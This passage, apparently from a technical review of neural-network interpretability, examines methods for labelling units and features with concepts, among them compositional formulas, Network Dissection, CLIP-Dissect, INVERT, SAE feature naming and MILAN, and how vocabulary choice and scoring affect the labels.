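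The formulas returned by beam search and optimal search can differ more in meaning than in score. For one unit, the beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", which also includes sinks of other colors. For another, the beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, which can't be checked because the dataset has none. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has exactly the same score but doesn't exclude ball pits in dining rooms.

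### Sports fields and vertical rails

Longer formulas describe unit 106 better than a single word does. Its best single-word label, "bullring", has an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 with three words and 0.17 with ten. The ten-word formula includes bullring, pitch, volleyball court, batter's box, baseball stadium, baseball field, tennis court and badminton court, and excludes football field and railing. The included words are clearly related, and Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields in general, apart from football fields, which is a much broader concept than "bullring".

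The list is much less helpful for the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which Mu and Andreas judged from the pictures to be a detector of vertical rails. Cradles have slats, fire escapes have railings, and buses presumably have upright bars or window frames, though the three objects don't belong to any ordinary category. The dictionary has no word for vertical rails, so the search returned three objects that have them and are in the dictionary.

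The formula and the "vertical rails" reading agree on most of the pictures in the dataset, so the IoU can't show which is right. They could be tested on pictures where they disagree, such as a picket fence, the bars of a prison cell, or a cradle with solid sides. In a related experiment, Mu and Andreas pasted a cradle into a picture of a street, and the network's prediction changed to "fire escape". This is consistent with the network treating cradles and fire escapes as similar, but it would also happen if a unit responded to them as two unrelated things. When they varied the size and position of the pasted piece, the effect was also less reliable than in a similar test with an igloo. The case for vertical rails therefore rests mainly on what people saw in the pictures, though vertical rails are a more natural explanation than three separate detectors in one unit.

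### Deciding which words are related

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand, along with their ten-word formulas, to find out how often units combine unrelated things. They judged 88 (69%) meaningful and 40 (31%) polysemantic. Of the meaningful units, 50 had formulas whose words were related, such as different kinds of tower. Another 28 were like the vertical-rails unit, with a common theme in the pictures but not in the words. The last 10 were what they call specializations, where the formula narrows a word down, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

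If Mu and Andreas had judged from the formulas alone, the share of units counted as polysemantic would have been 53% (68 of 128) instead of 31%, because it would have included the 28 units with a theme only in the pictures. The verdict also depends on how easily a person sees a theme in a set of pictures, and the procedure sets no standard for that. Mu and Andreas published their verdicts on units 0 to 39, and some are debatable.

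| Unit | Best formula with three words | Verdict | Theme or themes named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | sea OR marsh OR lake | related words | islands, grass, water |
| 10 | (highway OR cultivated field) AND NOT sky | polysemantic | mountains, highway |
| 4 | courthouse OR throne room OR ballroom | polysemantic | columns, chandeliers |
| 36 | boat OR ship OR aircraft carrier | theme in the pictures only | complex white structures |
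| 5 | slum OR toilet OR pantry | theme in the pictures only | debris |
| 34 | child's room OR dorm room OR youth hostel | polysemantic | beds and shelves |

Another reader might say that unit 4 responds to grand interiors and unit 34 to cramped bedrooms, and count both as meaningful. The same reader might doubt that "complex white structures" describes unit 36, since its ten-word formula also includes a cannon, a workshop and a roller coaster. The 31% is therefore the share of units for which these two researchers found no single theme that satisfied them. As an estimate of polysemanticity, it is too high if they overlooked themes and too low if they were generous in accepting them.

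A longer formula can hide the right word even when the vocabulary contains it. Mu and Andreas describe unit 32 as a detector of red things, and its best single word is "red", which scores 0.045. But with three words the search returns "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", which scores 0.058, and the ten-word formula adds throne rooms, telephone booths and buses. The three places probably score higher than "red" because of the size mismatch that lowers color scores in Network Dissection. Red things cover far more area than the 0.5% where the unit is active, while a handful of rare red places comes closer to that size.

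### Why longer formulas fit better

Longer formulas, like longer word lists, can't lower a unit's best score. How much it rises depends on how easy it is to find a word worth adding. Suppose a formula shares I pixels with the unit's active area and their union has U pixels, so that the score is I/U. Now add a word with OR. Let h be the number of newly covered pixels on which the unit is active (hits), and m the number on which it is silent (misses). The new score is

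(I + h) / (U + m)

which is higher than I/U whenever h/m is higher than I/U. At a score of 0.059, the average for one word, about six hits for every 100 misses are enough. In other words, a word can improve the formula even if the unit is silent on 94% of the area that the word adds. Some Broden words appear in only ten or so pictures, and a word that rare can pass this test by luck if the unit happens to be active over a good part of one or two of them. The test gets harder as the score rises, which is one reason the gains tail off.

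The same arithmetic applies to NOT. Removing an area raises the score if the area's ratio of hits to misses is below the current score. For unit 106, with a score of around 0.17, adding "NOT football field" raises the score if the unit is active on less than about a seventh of the area removed. The unit could therefore be up to 29 times as active there as its average of 0.5%. It may respond less to football fields than to tennis courts, but the formula doesn't show that it ignores them.

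La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially. Mu and Andreas report a rise from 0.059 with one word to 0.099 with ten, but they measured both scores on the pictures they used for the search. To check how much of the rise is artificial, one could run the same search, with the same length limit, on units that have learned nothing, such as those of an untrained network. One could also choose formulas using half of the pictures and score them on the other half, where words included by chance should no longer raise the score.

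La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks. It kept returning what they call default labels, mostly unions of colors such as "black OR blue OR grey". The search didn't return lists of sports fields for untrained units, which is good evidence that a formula like the one for unit 106 reflects something the network learned. The comparison doesn't establish how many of the formula's ten words are justified.

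Mu and Andreas also find that longer labels are more often unique. With one word, only 42% of the labels belong to a single unit, and "pool table" is the label for 15 units. With three words, 97% of the labels are unique, and with ten words all of them are. They take this as a sign that units are more specialized than Network Dissection suggests. They may be right, but with billions of formulas available, 512 units would hardly ever share one even if the differences between them were noise.

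Mu and Andreas's edited pictures are more convincing, because they test a formula on something the search never used. One unit that contributes to the prediction "swimming hole" has a formula for water that isn't blue. When they made the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto" in this network and several others. Another unit contributes to "clean room" and also responds to igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", though only in the network they had labelled. These are a few chosen examples, so they show that some formulas predict the network's behaviour, but not how many do.

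### Formulas for sentences

The method also works on text, with words that describe sentences instead of areas. Mu and Andreas applied it to a network for natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The probe dataset had 10,000 sentence pairs. The vocabulary consisted of the 2,000 most common words and a set of part-of-speech tags, each recorded separately for the premise and the hypothesis. Four more features recorded whether the two sentences shared more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their words. Besides AND, OR and NOT, they used an operator called NEIGHBORS, which stands for the five words closest to a given word in a standard model of word similarity.

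Many of the formulas were crude rules of thumb. For example, Unit 39 is active when the hypothesis contains "nobody", and its activity pushes the network towards "contradiction". Mu and Andreas took a test pair with the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" and changed the hypothesis from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the premise neither confirms nor rules out. The network's prediction changed from "follows" to "contradicts", as expected from the formula.

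Mu and Andreas then compared each unit's IoU with the network's accuracy on the inputs that activate it. The correlation was positive in the image network (0.31) and negative in the language network (−0.60). They attribute the difference to the vocabulary. Objects and their parts are relevant to recognising a place, so an image unit that matches them is probably useful. Single words and word overlap are too simple for judging whether one sentence follows from another, so a language unit that matches them well is probably relying on a shortcut. They conclude that the link between interpretability and accuracy depends on which concepts one searches for. If the vocabulary had included logical relations between the sentences, the best-matched units might have been the most accurate.

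The explanation is plausible, but part of the −0.60 could come from how often units are active. A unit counts as active here whenever its activation is above zero, so some units are active much more often than others. If a unit is active on half of the pairs, a formula that is true of every pair already has an IoU of 0.5. Mu and Andreas give unit 473 as an example of a unit that the vocabulary does not explain well, yet its IoU is 0.586, far above the 0.239 of a unit with a clear rule about sitting, eating and sleeping. The formula for unit 473 requires little more than a noun in the premise, which almost any sentence has. Comparing equally active units would test whether activation frequency contributes to the −0.60.

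### Labelling each range of activation

All the image labels so far describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues also labeled the weaker ones. They used a clustering algorithm to sort each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for the best three-word formula for each range. In the last layer of a ResNet18, 93% of the formulas for the lowest range were default labels, like those from untrained networks. The figure was 37% for the second-lowest range and almost zero above that. So weak activations in this network mostly don't match any concept that the vocabulary can express.

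These uninformative labels have the best scores. The average IoU is 0.27 in the lowest range and falls steadily to 0.09 in the highest. As with the language units, a large active area makes a high score easy to get, so scores for different ranges are not comparable.

Between the extremes, many units become more specific as the activation rises. Unit 455 responds to streets in general at lower activations and to streets in particular settings at higher ones. Other units respond to different subjects in different activation ranges. The formulas for unit 368 are about windmills, closets and amusement parks, depending on the range, so its label depends on where the researcher sets the threshold.

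La Rosa and colleagues also repeated the hand inspection on 128 units, and counted a unit as polysemantic unless its labels were related across all five activation ranges. About 85% were polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found at the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues note that the judgement is subjective. It is also much harder for a unit to pass in five ranges than in one. If each range had a separate 31% chance of containing unrelated words, 84% of units would fail in at least one. The ranges aren't really independent, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that the higher figure needn't mean that units are more polysemantic at lower activations.

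### Letting the user name the concepts

Formulas can only combine words that somebody has already annotated. La Rosa and Gilpin removed this limit in their work on open vocabularies. The user writes any list of concepts, and a segmentation model called CAT-Seg marks them in the pictures. The search then runs as before, with three-word formulas and five ranges of activation. The user can also keep several lists, such as one for bird species and one for bird parts, and see how a unit's label changes between them.

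From the lowest range of activations to the highest, 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of the labels matched those based on human outlines of the ADE20K concepts. Default labels are common at the low end, which makes the good agreement there less impressive. In the highest range, where labels are supposed to be most informative, almost half differed.

Some of the differences are plain errors by the segmentation model, such as vertical tanks marked as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin found these easy to spot in the pictures. More often the two versions chose words for similar things, such as "cdplayer" and "videoplayer". Differences in level of detail affected 12% of the concepts. A third of these could be merged under a broader term from WordNet, a database of word meanings, but "cushion" and "pillow" could not. The rest were pairs that nearly always appear together, such as "traffic light" and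 "road". Another 17% of the concepts appeared with their counterparts in more than half of the pictures. The remaining 19% had little or no such connection, and La Rosa and Gilpin attribute both groups to gaps in the vocabulary. When the right word is missing, small differences in the outlines are enough to change which poor substitute is chosen.

The average IoU in the top range was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with the human ones. Two sets of labels can therefore differ almost half the time and still fit about equally well, so IoU doesn't help in choosing between them.

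The benefit of naming one's own concepts is clearest for a network that classifies 200 species of birds. La Rosa and Gilpin had no human outlines of suitable concepts, so they first tried labelling the network's units with the ADE20K scenes. Labels in the top range included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. These scores are very high compared with the range's average of 0.052, and unit 106 reached only 0.17 with ten words. The "pool table" label is accurate in a narrow sense, because the unit is active on pool tables in pictures of rooms. But the network's training had nothing to do with pool tables, and the label doesn't explain what the unit does when the network is shown a bird.

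They then used pictures of birds and a list of species, colors, shapes and body parts. The average score in the top range rose to 0.077. In a study, 100 participants rated the relevance of the concepts from 1 to 5. The labels from scene pictures got 1.51, and those from the bird list got 4.30. A third method, which used a segmentation model limited to a fixed set of everyday objects, got 2.59. It often returned "bird", which is hard to fault but almost useless because it is true of every picture in the set. Participants rated this method's labels highest for matching the highlighted areas (3.83, against 3.32 for the bird list).

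La Rosa and Gilpin corrected the label "trade name, brand name" for neuron 1 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on places by adding words for shops and shop windows. They don't mention that Mu and Andreas had already labelled unit 1 in the same layer of the same kind of network, and that the best single word Mu and Andreas found for it was "shop window". The two are very likely the same unit. The earlier version of the ADE20K vocabulary, with 1,105 words, contained "shop window", but the later version didn't. A researcher who had only the later version could have concluded that the unit detects brand names.

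### Hierarchies of concepts

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, a method that needs only a label for each picture, not outlines. It adds 473 broader terms from WordNet to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so a formula can combine broad and specific terms, as in "recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup". INVERT replaces IoU with AUC, the probability that a random picture with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random picture without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

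This changes which labels score highest, because the AUC hardly drops when a label leaves out some of the things a unit responds to. If a unit responded strongly to both chameleons and fire engines, "chameleon" alone would score close to 1, because fire engines are a tiny share of the other pictures. Bykov and colleagues found that the best scores usually went to a single narrow class. To get broader labels, they set a minimum share of the pictures that a label has to cover, so how general a unit looks depends partly on the minimum the user chooses. For one unit, raising this minimum changed the label from three kinds of large vehicle, with an AUC of 0.96, to "public transport OR motor vehicle" without cars, with an AUC of 0.82.

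They also test whether a label's score could be due to chance, a concern they raise about the small IoU scores in Network Dissection. Because the label is the best of 1,473 terms, it needs a much stricter threshold than the usual 5% level, which dozens of terms would pass even for a unit with random activations. At the usual level, the test would be decisive only for a label chosen in advance.

Here too, a label can score highly even when the vocabulary lacks the right concept. INVERT labelled one ResNet18 unit "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues were able to correct the label because they knew that networks trained on ImageNet often respond to Chinese watermarks and suspected that this concept was missing. They added 50 pictures with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, and the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The unit is also one of the three that contribute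 most to the class "carton".

The largest vocabulary of this kind has about two million classes, taken from Wikipedia's category hierarchy. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) and *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) use it for *concept induction*, in which a system searches for a description that is true of pictures that activate a unit and false of pictures that don't. Because the hierarchy records which classes belong to which, the system can find a general term even if no annotator used it. The researchers then collect new pictures of the proposed concept from the web and test whether the unit responds to them, the kind of independent check that Mu and Andreas's scores lack.

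Even with two million classes, the system could not produce the label "vertical rails", because it uses only the objects that ADE20K annotators listed in each picture, such as "door", and the more general terms that the hierarchy adds for them. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) addresses this by describing patches of each picture with measured quantities instead of object names, and by labelling units at three depths of the network instead of only the last dense layer. A unit for vertical rails could then get a label based on the direction and spacing of edges, if those were among the quantities measured.

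## Word lists scored by an image-text model

Most of the vocabularies described so far come with pictures in which people, or a model trained on their annotations, have marked each concept. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2022, needs only a list of words and a set of unlabelled pictures. A model trained on captioned pictures estimates how well each word fits each picture.

The image-text model is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP is trained on batches of pictures with captions. Training adjusts both encoders so that each picture's embedding points in nearly the same direction as the embedding of its own caption, and away from those of the other captions in the batch. After training, CLIP can sort pictures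 into any set of classes the user names, by picking the name whose embedding is most similar to the picture's.

### From a word list to a label

CLIP-Dissect labels a unit in three steps. The first uses only CLIP, which embeds every probe picture and every word, and records the similarity between each picture and each word in a table P. The second step runs the subject model on the same pictures and records the unit's activations as a vector with one number per picture. If the unit is a convolutional channel, each number is the average of its activation map. The third step compares this vector with each word's column in P, and the best-matching word becomes the label.

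Label accuracy depends heavily on how the vector is compared with the column. When Oikarinen and Weng used plain cosine similarity on units whose correct names were known, only 15.9% were named correctly. They suspect that it puts too much weight on pictures that hardly activate the unit. With their preferred measure, SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information), 95% of the same units were named correctly.

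SoftWPMI first turns the similarities for each picture into probabilities with a softmax, a formula that makes them add up to 1 over the whole list:

p(t | x) = exp(a · P(x, t)) / Σ exp(a · P(x, s))

The sum runs over every word s on the list, and the scale a is 10. The score of word t for unit k is then

score(t, k) = Σ log(1 + m(x) · (p(t | x) − 1)) − λ log p(t)

with the sum running over the pictures. Here m(x) is the assumed chance that picture x is a true example of what the unit detects. It is 0.998 for the picture that activates the unit most, falls steadily to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all the others, which therefore add nothing to the score. If m(x) were exactly 1, the picture would add log p(t | x), so a word does well if it is probable on most of the top 100 pictures. The last term is a correction for common words. It uses p(t), which is how well the word fits the top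 pictures of the layer's units on average, and λ is set to 1.

The whole procedure labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

### Words compete for probability

CLIP-Dissect always picks the best-scoring label from a supplied list, by default the 20,000 most common English words. Oikarinen and Weng nevertheless describe their concepts as open-ended, and *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) lists CLIP-Dissect among the methods with an open vocabulary. The word list is a text file, so it is easier to change than Broden.

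The list also affects the scores of the words on it. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 with "zebra" and 0.28 with "horse", and the scale is 10. Then somebody adds "stripes", with a similarity of 0.32.

| Word | Similarity | Probability with two words | Probability with three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| horse | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| stripes | 0.32 | not on the list | 0.40 |

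Adding "stripes" to the word list lowers the probability of "zebra" from 0.55 to 0.33, although the unit, the picture and CLIP haven't changed. "Zebra" is still 1.22 times as probable as "horse", so a new word can't change the order of the old ones on a single picture, but it can over many pictures. "Stripes" lowers the other words' probabilities mainly on striped pictures, so those pictures count for less in the total, and a word that did best on them may rank below one that did best elsewhere.

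The example exaggerates the effect of a single word. If the list already had 20,000 words with a similarity of 0.20, adding "stripes" would lower each one's probability by less than 0.02%. Noticeable changes would take hundreds or thousands of new words, as when a researcher replaces common English words with species names.

The correction term lowers the scores of words that fit the top pictures of most units in a layer, as "outdoors" might, so that more specific words can outscore them. It doesn't help when a concept is missing from the list. It also makes up only part of the probability that "zebra" loses to "stripes" on the pictures of a stripe-sensitive unit, because that loss is larger than on the pictures of the average unit. In a layer with many dog units, the correction penalizes "dog" as a common word, so one of those units could end up with a rarer but less accurate label.

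A picture of a zebra also shows stripes, an animal and probably some grass, so a high probability for one of these words should not lower the others. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, point out that most images contain several concepts and expect softmax-based models to handle such images poorly. They instead used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP whose training treats each picture-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question. The probability of a word is σ(a · (similarity + b)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. They chose a and b to make the probabilities agree with ImageNet's labels. Adding "stripes" to the word list leaves the probability of "zebra" unchanged, though the list still determines which words can become labels.

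Their method also replaces the single word with a weighted sum of up to ten words, such as 2 × "dog" + 1 × "pet". It picks the words and weights that best predict the unit's activation over the whole probe dataset.

### Comparing lists when the right name is known

In their first paper, Oikarinen and Weng tested the effect of the word list on the output layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each unit in that layer stands for one class, so its true name is known. They compared embeddings from a language model to score how close each label was in meaning to the true name, with a score of 1 for an identical meaning.

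| Word list | Average similarity to the true name |
|---|---|
| Broden's words | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| the 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

A longer list of common words helps somewhat, but the class names do far better with a twentieth of the words. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because a list of single words can't include a name like "sea lion". With the 20,000-word list, replacing ImageNet's pictures with Broden's lowers the similarity from 0.53 to 0.39, and replacing them with CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 classes, lowers it to 0.37.

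A separate test used the same words and pictures for both methods and changed only the scoring. It covered 267 output units whose names are all in Broden, from a network trained on places. CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% of them and Network Dissection for 44%, so at least some of CLIP-Dissect's advantage comes from something other than a longer vocabulary.

The results for output units may not carry over to hidden units. Kopf and colleagues note that this kind of evaluation covers only output units and fixed labels. Training ties each output unit to a named class, so a word list that includes the name contains a correct label for the unit. A hidden unit may respond to a texture, part of an object or several unrelated things, and there may be no correct label to put on the list.

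In the 2024 paper, Oikarinen and Weng compared word lists on units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. They used each unit's weighted sum of words to predict its activations on new pictures, then calculated the correlation with the real activations. A mixed list of 8,438 terms (class names, Broden's words and common nouns) scored 0.377, the 20,000 common words scored 0.356, and the ImageNet class names alone scored 0.338. The class names were therefore the worst of the three lists for these hidden units, though they were by far the best for output units. The mixed list also did better than the longer list of common words, which Oikarinen and Weng suggest may be noisier and lack some precise terms.

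The differences between these lists are small, perhaps because each description is a weighted sum of terms. Descriptions averaged 4.7 terms, and several terms together can make up for a missing one, as terms joined by OR did in the formulas. A method that allows only one word per unit might depend more on its list.

Changing the image-text model made a slightly bigger difference. Replacing SigLIP with CLIP lowered the score from 0.377 to 0.324. This comparison probably favours SigLIP, because another SigLIP model identified the concepts in the new pictures, and models of the same family are likely to make similar mistakes. When a CLIP model identified the concepts instead, the score of the SigLIP-based descriptions fell from 0.377 to 0.296. The score of descriptions based on ImageNet's labels fell less, from 0.292 to 0.255. These figures are averages, so they don't show how many units got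 different words. La Rosa and Gilpin's comparison of human and automatic outlines suggests that many labels can change while the average score hardly changes.

### Counting interpretable units

CLIP-Dissect can also classify units as interpretable or not, using a cutoff on the SoftWPMI score. Oikarinen and Weng set the cutoff at 0.16, based on ratings of 500 randomly chosen units. Two people looked at the ten images that most activated each unit and rated its label 1 if it matched them, 0.5 if it partly matched and 0 if it didn't. The average rating across all 500 units was 0.655. The cutoff is the lowest score at which the units that pass have an average rating of at least 0.75.

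In a ResNet-18 trained on places, 69.7% of units pass the cutoff, and in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, 77.8% do. Oikarinen and Weng take this to mean that around 20–30% of units have no simple explanation. That seems too strong. Labels of units below the cutoff still had an average rating of 0.53, so raters evidently found a fair number of them acceptable. Other units may have failed because the right word wasn't on the list.

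These percentages also depend on the length of the list, because each added word takes a share of the probability. Adding words can therefore lower a unit's best SoftWPMI score, but it can never lower its best IoU. In an invented layer of 2,048 units, "zebra" has a similarity of 0.30 with each of the first unit's top 100 pictures, and every other word has 0.20. For the other 2,047 units, every word has a similarity of 0.20 with all of the top pictures. By the formula above, "zebra" scores about 7.6 for the first unit if the list has 1,000 words, and about 0.8 if it has 20,000.

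Real similarities are much less tidy, but the example shows that a cutoff of 0.16 applies only to the list it was set with. With a shorter list, more units might pass even if their labels were worse. Comparing lists would require setting a new cutoff for each, based on new ratings. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applies CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers (image networks built like language models), uses an adaptive cutoff instead of a fixed one, but the scores still depend on the list the researcher supplied.

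### Zebras for stripes

CLIP-Dissect sometimes chooses a poor label even when its word list contains a better one. Oikarinen and Weng describe several such mistakes in the first layer of a ResNet-152. The method labelled one unit "zebra", though it probably detects stripes, and another "underwater", though "blue" is probably closer (human annotators made the same mistake). The default list must include "stripes", because the method gave that label to a unit in another network, and "blue" is surely among the 20,000 most common words too.

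Oikarinen and Weng say these errors occur because the method confuses a concept with the objects that go with it. CLIP compares a word with a whole picture, and CLIP-Dissect ignores where in the picture the unit is active. Network Dissection would detect it if a unit were active on the blue water but not on the fish. Captions may add to the problem, since people are more likely to write "a zebra" under a photograph than "black and white stripes". The method entirely missed that a third unit was active on white backgrounds.

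A fourth unit was labelled "music". Neither the human annotators nor MILAN, a model trained to describe units, found a clear concept for it. The unit may have received such a broad label only because no word in the list fit it well.

*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* tested CLIP-Dissect's labels on new pictures of the things they name, counting how many pictures activated the unit to more than 80% of its maximum. Only eight labels passed. For one unit labelled "bathroom", 93% of bathroom pictures activated it strongly, compared with 44% of other pictures. For another "bathroom" unit, the figures were 2% and 32%. Three units labelled "restaurants" responded strongly to restaurants less often than to other pictures. The gap was small for two (55% and 59% for the first) but wider for the third (24% and 38%). The label could still describe the pictures used to assign it, but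 it is a bad guide to what else activates the unit.

### Naming dog breeds without pictures of dogs

CLIP-Dissect can also name things that appear in none of the probe pictures. Oikarinen and Weng used pictures from CIFAR-100, which has no dogs or birds, to label the output units of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect still gave the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It correctly named the units for the little blue heron and the great white heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection cannot do this, because a concept that appears in no picture always has an IoU of zero.

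This is possible because SoftWPMI only compares words with each other and doesn't test whether a word is true of a picture. A heron unit is more active on some of the dolphin pictures than on other pictures, perhaps because of a curved outline against water. CLIP's similarity for the heron's name is presumably a little higher on those pictures too. That similarity can be low overall, as long as the name gains more from these pictures than other words do, relative to its usual level in the layer.

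The names in these labels therefore come from the list and from what CLIP learned from captions, while the probe pictures are only points of comparison. The right breed could win only because its name was on the list. The result was often correct in this test, which is impressive, but researchers could confirm this only because output units have known names. If a hidden unit got the label "heron" from the same pictures, somebody checking its top pictures would see dolphins and reject the label, even if the unit did detect herons. The opposite mistake is just as possible, since a unit that detects curved outlines could also be labelled "heron". The "zebra" label for a stripe detector may be an example.

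### Naming sparse autoencoder features

Researchers have also used word lists to name SAE features in CLIP itself, where the list can do its work without probe pictures. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an SAE on the image embeddings from a CLIP model. To rebuild an embedding, the decoder adds up one vector for each active feature, multiplied by that feature's activation. These vectors are in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so Rao and colleagues could compare them directly with words:

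label(c) = arg max over v in V of cos(p_c, T(v))

Here p_c is the decoder's vector for feature c, V is the list of 20,000 common words and T(v) is the text embedding of word v. Without a softmax, each word's score is independent of the others, so adding words can again raise the best score but not lower it.

The resulting names include "turquoise", "sunglasses" and "asleep", and the "asleep" feature is active on sleeping animals of several species. These features have vectors that closely match a word. Names get less accurate as the similarity falls, and Rao and colleagues conclude that a larger vocabulary could improve them considerably. That is probably true for some features, but people in their user study also found the top pictures of low-similarity features less consistent with each other. More words wouldn't help with a feature whose pictures have nothing in common.

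Many features may be in one of these two groups. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, matched decoder vectors to a fixed vocabulary in much the same way and verified just over 120 concepts. Their SAEs had between 4,096 and 24,576 features, so this would be only about 3% of the features in even the smallest SAE. As with Network Dissection, an unnamed feature may still have a clear meaning, especially if the check is strict.

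*Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds the sparse features into the CLIP model, so the same feature can be active on both words and pictures. To name a feature, the researchers run a vocabulary of 98,619 words through the model and see which words activate the feature most. They compared each feature's top words with its top pictures from a sample of 80,000 and found a close match for most features. The "dog" feature, for instance, is active on photographs, abstract logos and pictures of text. Because the method lists several top words for each feature instead of a single label, a reader can see whether the words share a theme.

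Both this approach and Rao and colleagues' method depend on the model representing a word and the thing it names similarly. High CLIP similarity between a label and a feature is therefore weak evidence that the label is right. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to measuring label quality by CLIP similarity in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*. They instead test whether a label can be used to predict which new pictures activate the feature.

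### Beyond the top pictures

SoftWPMI uses only the 100 pictures that activate a unit most. To measure how much such pictures matter, Oikarinen and Weng set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every picture in ImageNet's validation set. On average, the top 100 pictures accounted for only 1.5% of a unit's total effect, and the top tenth of all pictures for 31%. One unit responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a label based on its top 100 pictures would leave out the animals.

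The top pictures can also be atypical of the concept. For example, Meissen and colleagues say that a feature for pale staining in tissue samples may be most active on empty slides.

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested labels on pictures from the whole range of a unit's activations. They scored each label by the correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of the named concept. They first used SigLIP to judge which concepts were present, and limited every method to a single word or description per unit.

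| Method | Source of the label | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| INVERT | image labels | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| CLIP-Dissect | word list | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| Linear Explanations | image labels | 0.179 | 0.270 |
| Linear Explanations | word list, scored by SigLIP | 0.241 | 0.297 |
| MILAN | trained description model | 0.092 | 0.019 |
| DnD | language model | 0.153 | 0.105 |
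| MAIA | language model | 0.140 | 0.150 |

The two versions of Linear Explanations fit words to activations in the same way, so the difference in their scores comes from the vocabulary and from whether a person or SigLIP marks the concepts. The version with the word list scores higher in both networks. Part of that advantage could again come from using SigLIP both to mark the concepts and to score the explanations. Network Dissection and MILAN score low on the vision transformer partly because both expect a map of activations, and these units have only one number per picture.

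Human raters then judged the five best methods on 100 units from each network. Labelling all 50,000 pictures for a single unit and label would have cost about $600, so the researchers chose 180 pictures per unit that were likely to be informative and combined three people's answers for each picture, allowing for an error rate of about 23%. The study cost $2,160, which they estimate is about a fortieth of what it would have cost with random pictures and majority votes.

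Linear Explanations came first here too. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, this is because Linear Explanations is the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. SigLIP had some influence on this result too, because its estimates were the starting point for combining the human answers. Without those estimates, Linear Explanations still led CLIP-Dissect, but the lead shrank from 0.04 to 0.02 in the ResNet-50 and from 0.09 to less than 0.01 in the vision transformer.

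Even the best average correlation was only about 0.2, which means that the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. This is partly because each label was limited to one concept. Linear Explanations reached 0.377 in the ResNet-50 when it could use several words (with SigLIP as the judge). DnD and MAIA, which use language models to write free-form descriptions, did no better than the simpler methods. The researchers found that these descriptions varied more in quality and were often too specific, because they were based on the pictures that activated each unit most.

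## Language models that write the description

Nearly all the vocabularies discussed so far have been fixed lists. A language model that writes its own descriptions can use phrases that nobody listed in advance, such as "splashes of water", but its training, its prompt and the examples it is given make some wordings much more likely than others.

### Captions learned from people

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which learns to describe units from descriptions people wrote. The researchers took about 20,000 units from seven image networks. For each unit, they found the 15 pictures that activated it most and highlighted the regions where it was active. Three people then each summed up the set in a sentence, after being told that the regions might all show the same thing or several different things.

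MILAN consists of two models trained on these captions. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would write description d for the set of regions E. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d for any unit at all. For a new unit, MILAN generates 50 captions that are likely for its regions and keeps the one with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

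where λ is 0.2. As in CLIP-Dissect's SoftWPMI score, the second term counts against descriptions that would suit almost any unit.

To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues left one network out of the training data and compared MILAN's descriptions of that network's units with people's, using BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning and gives identical texts a 1. On four image classifiers, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, and Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25. Different people's captions for the same unit were less alike, scoring between 0.17 and 0.27. A short, typical phrase can be fairly close to three captions that are far from each other, so these scores don't make MILAN better than people.

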